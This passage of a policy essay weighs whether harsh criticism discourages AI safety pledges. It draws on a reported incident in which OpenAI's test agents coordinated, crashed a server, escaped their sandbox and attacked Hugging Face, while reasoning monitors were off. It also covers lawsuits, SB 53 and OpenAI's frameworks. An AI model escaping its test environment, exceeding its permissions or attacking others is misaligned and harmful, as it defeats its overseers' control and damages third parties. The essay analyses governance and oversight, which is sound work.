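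OpenAI also had more warning. Its staff noticed in May that agents were communicating, but did not see why it mattered. On 27 June, investigators linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. In March, the company had published an account of how it monitored agents internally. It later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

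The companies' disclosures differed too. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed this five days later. Anthropic published an account of three incidents on 30 July. Meta's incident seems to have become public through a press report in early August.

In late August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, published an independent investigation. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also pointed to stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents act against instructions. This was a serious response, and critics who demand openness from OpenAI should credit it for these reports.

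California sued anyway, asking a court in November to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices. Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major lab had identified. California does not seem to have sued Anthropic or Meta over their incidents.

Pusateri is right that other laboratories struggle to control their models too. But the California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it missed or ignored warning signs for weeks. Further attacks came to light afterwards, including one on a foreign government's database of health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also says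 that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI may be able to rebut some of this in court, but if it is largely true, California had ample reason to sue OpenAI first.

California's general principle is that AI companies, "like any business", have to develop their products safely, openly and within the law, which fits a single standard. California also argues that the attack was foreseeable, partly because OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This is the same argument as the one about laboratory A's knowledge, and it would apply equally to a company that had given the same warnings but made no promises.

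The state's claim that OpenAI misled people depends more on what the company said. A developer that had never described its safeguards could not have made false statements about them. But making a false statement about safeguards is itself conduct, and the law forbids every business from doing it. Anthropic or Meta would face the same claim if they had told the public that their tests were constantly monitored when they were not.

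OpenAI's past as a charity may also have put pressure on California to act. The state's agreement with OpenAI over the 2025 restructuring requires the company's leaders to meet the state's lawyers regularly. When Bonta announced the agreement, he said it would ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Department of Justice. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents were attacking another company. Bonta's office knew OpenAI better than it knew Anthropic or Meta, and it would have looked foolish if it had done nothing. The office also named the nonprofit as a defendant alongside the company.

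This could explain why California moved quickly, but OpenAI's conduct is enough to explain why the state sued. In 2023 California was one of dozens of states that sued Meta over harm to young users, though Meta had never been a charity or promised to stop competing with anyone. If hundreds of Meta's agents had attacked another company after two months of warnings, California would very probably have sued Meta over that too. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded safety documents from Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

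Some of the apparent difference between the incidents may come from unequal scrutiny. METR and Redwood Research examined what OpenAI's agents did, while Anthropic investigated its own incidents and the public knows about Meta's mainly from the press. OpenAI's incident was almost certainly the largest now known, but nobody outside Meta has shown that Meta supervised its tests better than OpenAI did. A regulator who wanted to treat the three companies alike would begin by asking Meta for the same records.

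## Whether harsher judgement discourages safety pledges

OpenAI published far more about its agents' attack on Hugging Face than Meta did about its own incident, which gave its critics far more to quote. If critics are hardest on the companies that disclose the most, other companies may disclose less. Harsher judgement may also lead companies to make fewer safety pledges, because a developer can only be accused of breaking pledges it has made.

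### Andrew Critch's warning

Andrew Critch, a researcher who had spent about 12 years trying to reduce the risk of human extinction, argued in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that the world was "vilifying OpenAI too much". OpenAI was an easier target than other laboratories because it had released its products widely and talked openly about its plans. Critch called attacking it for this "shooting the messenger". He thought such attacks would push "present and future companies toward being less forthright", leaving the public less informed about the danger and less able to deal with it.

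Critch had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and he put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20 percent. He also thought Microsoft had deployed AI so recklessly that regulators should probably ban it from training large models. So he objected to critics who chose a target because it was easy to criticize, not to harsh judgement in general.

In the same post, he praised OpenAI's Charter because it "creates tremendous pressure on them from their staff and the public". This seems to support the opposite conclusion. The pressure exists only because people would criticise OpenAI for departing from the Charter, so anyone who wants the pressure has to accept some of the criticism.

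The two views are consistent, because in May 2023 Critch thought OpenAI was behaving as it had said it would. If he was right, most of the criticism punished OpenAI for being open. He could still have welcomed harsh criticism of a real breach. He wrote before OpenAI made its compute promise and a year before its exit agreements came to light.

This distinction may not reassure a company much. A developer considering publishing a charter will expect fair criticism if it breaks its word and some unfair criticism even if it doesn't, and it will count both as drawbacks.

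Critch gave one example of hostility backfiring. He said AI safety advocates had been "incredibly rude" to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and he partly blamed them for what he saw as a decline in the quality of LeCun's opinions about AI risk. But LeCun may have had other reasons for his views, and one person's reaction to rudeness is weak evidence about what companies will do.

OpenAI has continued to speak publicly about safety since then. It made the compute promise two months after Critch's post. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published while the company was under heavy criticism for the Hugging Face attack, describes its new monitoring in some detail. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects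 them to pause the activity. The company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September and *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, two days after California sued.

These publications are evidence against the idea that criticism silences companies. But OpenAI presented much of their content as aims and "initial guidelines" that it expected to change, which are easier to drop than a pledge of a fixed share of compute. Criticism may have made OpenAI's pledges less firm without reducing their number.

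### A model of the decision to pledge

A small model with invented numbers shows when harsh judgement would backfire. Suppose a pledge is worth 10 to a developer in recruits, goodwill and the trust of officials. The burden of keeping it is 6 in normal times and 30 in hard times, such as when a rival is about to overtake the developer. Normal and hard times are equally likely, and outsiders catch half of all breaches.

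If nobody penalises a breach, the developer pledges, never keeps its word and gains 10. If critics impose a penalty of 16 whenever they catch a breach, the developer loses 8 on average by breaking the pledge. It then keeps its word in normal times, when it loses only 6 by doing so, and breaks it in hard times. These losses average 7, so pledging still brings a net gain of 3.

At a penalty of 40, the developer loses 20 on average from a breach. That is still less than 30, so it would break its word in hard times, and its average loss would be 13. Pledging would leave it 3 worse off, so it stays silent. The harsher critics get no pledge and lose the good behaviour in normal times that milder critics had secured.

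Now suppose that the developer loses 5 by staying silent, perhaps because recruits and officials distrust a company that promises nothing. It pledges again, because losing 3 is better than losing 5.

| Penalty for a breach, if caught | Cost of silence | What the developer does | Gain from pledging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Pledges and never keeps its word | 10 |
| 16 | 0 | Pledges and keeps its word in normal times | 3 |
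| 40 | 0 | Stays silent | −3 |
| 40 | 5 | Pledges and keeps its word in normal times | −3 |
| 70 | 9 | Pledges and always keeps its word | −8 |

When a developer loses nothing by staying silent, a penalty helps only if it is between 12 and 28. Below 12, the developer never keeps its word, and above 28 it makes no pledge. Each additional point the developer loses by staying silent raises the upper limit by 4.

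The last row is the important one for safety, because a pledge matters most in hard times. The penalty has to be more than 60 to make the developer keep its word then. But a developer that always keeps its word loses 18 on average and gains only 10, so it will pledge only if staying silent would leave it more than 8 worse off. Critics who want pledges to survive hard times therefore have to judge harshly both developers that break promises and those that make none.

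False accusations also weaken the incentive to keep a pledge. Suppose the penalty is 16, but critics also wrongly impose it one time in eight on a developer that has kept its word. The average loss from keeping the pledge in normal times is now 8, the same as from breaking it, so the developer has no incentive to keep it. Critics who want OpenAI to keep its promises risk weakening its incentive to do so if they say it has definitely broken its compute promise, because it has until July 2027 to deliver.

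Real critics can't choose a penalty together. Journalists, former employees, rivals and attorneys general each add their own, so the total may be far too high even if each is reasonable. Real developers are also less calculating than this hypothetical one, and some of their leaders would keep a promise at a loss because they had made it.

### Broken promises in American law

American privacy law punishes companies more readily for breaking a privacy promise than for never making one. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so the Federal Trade Commission has relied on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In 1998, in its first internet privacy case, it accused GeoCities, a web-hosting company, of misleading people about how it would use their personal information. If GeoCities had promised nothing, the Commission would probably have had to prove that the company's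 practices were unfair, meaning that they caused substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits didn't outweigh.

More websites began describing their privacy practices even though they could be punished for breaking their promises. In the Commission's surveys, the share of commercial websites that disclosed anything about how they handled personal information rose from 14 percent in 1998 to 88 percent in 2000. This was probably because silence had become risky, since the Commission was warning that it might ask Congress for a law if companies did not regulate themselves. California made privacy policies compulsory for most commercial websites from 2004. But many companies wrote loose policies full of things they "may" do, which are hard to break.

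California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, takes a similar approach to AI. It requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and implement a safety framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. So two developers could behave identically, and only the one with the stricter framework could be fined. Developers must still publish a framework, but this gives them a reason to promise as little as the law allows.

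In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law, saying OpenAI had broken it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law required little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it, and let companies change their plans as needed.

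### OpenAI's two safety frameworks

Three months later OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second, narrower safety policy and the one that the state can enforce. Not For Private Gain called it a "watered-down version" of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and listed four commitments that it lacked. The table below adds two differences that favour the second policy, based on the texts of both.

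| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If a model reaches the highest danger level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards | No rule to halt; OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Includes significant internal agents | Mostly left out |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it where it thinks this is warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
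| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Judges danger levels and safeguards, though executives can overrule it | Gives recommendations |
| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |

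So the newer framework applies to more kinds of danger and to smaller disasters, but OpenAI commits to doing less about them. OpenAI also set no danger levels for manipulation and described most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory, and both are dangers that the newer framework added.

OpenAI has an innocent explanation. When it announced the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the newer one covers specific legal duties in California and Europe. That explains well the longer list of dangers and the lower figures for harm, which follow the legal definitions. It also explains the timing at least as well as the Midas Project's accusation does.

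It doesn't fully explain why the rule about halting is missing. SB 53 lets a developer promise more than the minimum in the framework that the state can enforce. For hacking, OpenAI copied the older framework's definition of the highest danger level almost word for word, but left out the accompanying instruction to halt development. Halting is probably the most burdensome promise in the older framework, so it is the one a company would least want a regulator to be able to enforce.

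The fear of fines explains some of the other differences less well. OpenAI's promise of outside testing already depended on its own view of what was warranted and feasible, so OpenAI could easily have kept it in an enforceable document. A $1 million fine means very little to a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. OpenAI would worry much more about a finding that it had broken its own safety policy, because other people suing the company could use that finding.

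Even a company that meant to keep the rule might leave it out, because no company's lawyer would want a court to settle a question like the one raised by OpenAI's Astra model. In August 2026, OpenAI found signs that Astra had reached the highest level for hacking, which it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused much of its work on the model but kept some training going under stricter security. Whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule depends on whether it had by then "specified" good enough safeguards. OpenAI could point to the requirements it published in August, while Not For Private Gain thought OpenAI was improvising them.

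The possibility of enforcement therefore probably explains part of the difference between the frameworks, though only OpenAI's internal discussions could prove it. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra partly because of a danger level it had set in the older framework, which shows that a promise the regulator cannot enforce can still affect conduct.

### Companies that hide their green goals

Environmental researchers call it greenhushing when a company does something good for the environment and keeps quiet about it. In a 2022 survey of more than 1,200 companies, the climate consultancy South Pole found that about a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them. Fear of criticism is one possible reason, but a company might also keep quiet because some customers or politicians dislike such targets.

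Xavier Font and colleagues (2017) found a larger gap among 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District, which told customers about only 30 percent of their green practices. The owners seem to have kept quiet because they thought people on holiday did not want to hear about them, rather than because they feared activists.

*Strategic Silence* (2018) came closer to testing the motive. Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis studied American companies that had earned a place in a well-known sustainability index, and found that they were more likely to keep quiet about their inclusion when publicity might make them look hypocritical. This supports Critch, since the companies that kept quiet had something true and flattering to report.

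Keeping a pledge secret does more harm in AI safety than in climate policy, because outsiders can observe so little of AI safety for themselves. A company that hides its emissions target may still cut its emissions, so the secrecy does little harm to the climate. An AI developer could likewise give a fifth of its compute to safety without telling anyone, but outsiders would then have no pledge to hold it to when money ran short, and a researcher choosing between two employers could not take the commitment into account.

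### What an unenforced promise is worth

People who favour harsh judgement reply that the public learns nothing from an unenforceable pledge. In the model, when there is no penalty for breaking a pledge, every developer makes one whether or not it intends to keep it, so an official can't tell from the pledges who will keep them. If critics judged OpenAI leniently to encourage more pledges, they might get many worthless ones.

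A harsh penalty can even be useful because it discourages some developers from pledging. A second developer, for example, might have planned for hard times, so that it loses only 2 by keeping the pledge in normal times and 10 in hard ones. With a penalty of 40, this developer gains 4 by pledging and always keeps its word, while the first developer makes no pledge. An official can now tell the two apart, which was impossible when both pledged and neither kept its word.

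This is a good argument, and it complicates the advice to punish silence. If the penalty for silence is 5, the first developer pledges too, and the official can no longer tell which of them will keep its word in hard times. In this case, punishing silence produces more pledges but makes them less informative.

Even unenforced pledges carry some information. Some people dislike breaking their word even when nobody will find out, so their promises mean something without a penalty. A pledge also gives employees something to quote in an internal argument, which is part of the pressure that Critch saw in the Charter. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular company has employees who would quote it, or whether anyone listens to them.

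### Open revision and silent breach

Critics can partly avoid having to choose between silence and worthless pledges by going easier on a developer that admits it is changing a pledge. Suppose they still impose a penalty of 40 for a breach they uncover, but only 10 for a change that the developer announces and explains. In hard times the developer would rather announce a change than risk a secret breach, which brings an average penalty of 20. The average penalty from pledging falls to 8, so the developer gains 2 by pledging, even if silence carries no penalty.

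Critics must not be too forgiving, though. If the penalty for an announced change were below 6, the developer would announce one in normal times as well, and if it were above 14, the developer would not pledge at all. The lower limit is a reason to criticise Anthropic for dropping its pause commitments even though it published the change. The hypocrisy experiments suggest that people go easier on those who admit their failings, so judging companies this way would not be unnatural.

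In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI explained in advance when it might lower its standards. If a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might reduce its own, but only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and stay more careful than the rival. Critics may dislike this exception, but using it would not betray anyone who had read the framework.

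The procedure in the newer framework is weaker. OpenAI says it will publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. This is useful, but OpenAI could release a model under the new rules before anyone outside the company knew about them.

OpenAI came close to a proper revision in August 2026, when it told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, explained why, and described what it had already changed. Most of the document dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI's models were now reaching danger levels that had been hypothetical when it was written. But OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached the highest level, and Astra had probably already reached it. OpenAI deserves credit for its openness and some blame for being late.

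OpenAI's reply to the senators about the compute promise deserves much harsher judgement, because it denied that anything had changed. A company that revises a promise and denies doing so gets the benefit of the revision while avoiding criticism for it, and makes it harder for people who relied on the original wording to complain. If critics treat that no worse than an honest announcement, other companies have little reason to be honest about their own revisions.

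### Legal duties for companies that promise nothing

The most direct way to stop rewarding developers that make no safety pledges is to give every frontier developer the same minimum duties by law. Developers that promised nothing would still have those duties, and pledges that went further would remain voluntary, so they could still show which developers were willing to do more.

Some laws already apply to companies that say nothing about safety. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims. The suit also relies on public nuisance law, which concerns the danger a company creates and would apply just as well to one that had made no claims. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* reports that Florida alleges the company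 suppressed internal safety warnings. If Florida wins, companies will know that silence about a serious danger can count as deceiving customers.

The rules on reporting accidents are much weaker. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, but only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running when its agents escaped. By July 2026, when the article was published, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of a test environment, and outsiders could not tell whether other companies' models had done the same.

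Critch's warning applies well to such incidents, because a developer that reports an escape invites lawsuits and bad press that it might avoid by hiding the escape. OpenAI had less choice than most, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack, but a company whose agents had left fewer traces might have kept quiet. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought it was a strong law but that the work wasn't finished. The governor had vetoed his first attempt, and Wiener had softened the second after the industry objected.

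In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also urged governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems, and cited its own agents' attack on Hugging Face as a reason. A company that has already published a lot about its failures has a commercial interest in making its rivals do the same, but that doesn't make such a requirement a bad idea. A duty to report every escape from a test environment to a regulator, whether or not anyone got hurt, would be a small burden on careful developers. It would also let officials compare OpenAI's record with Meta's without relying on what each company chose to disclose.
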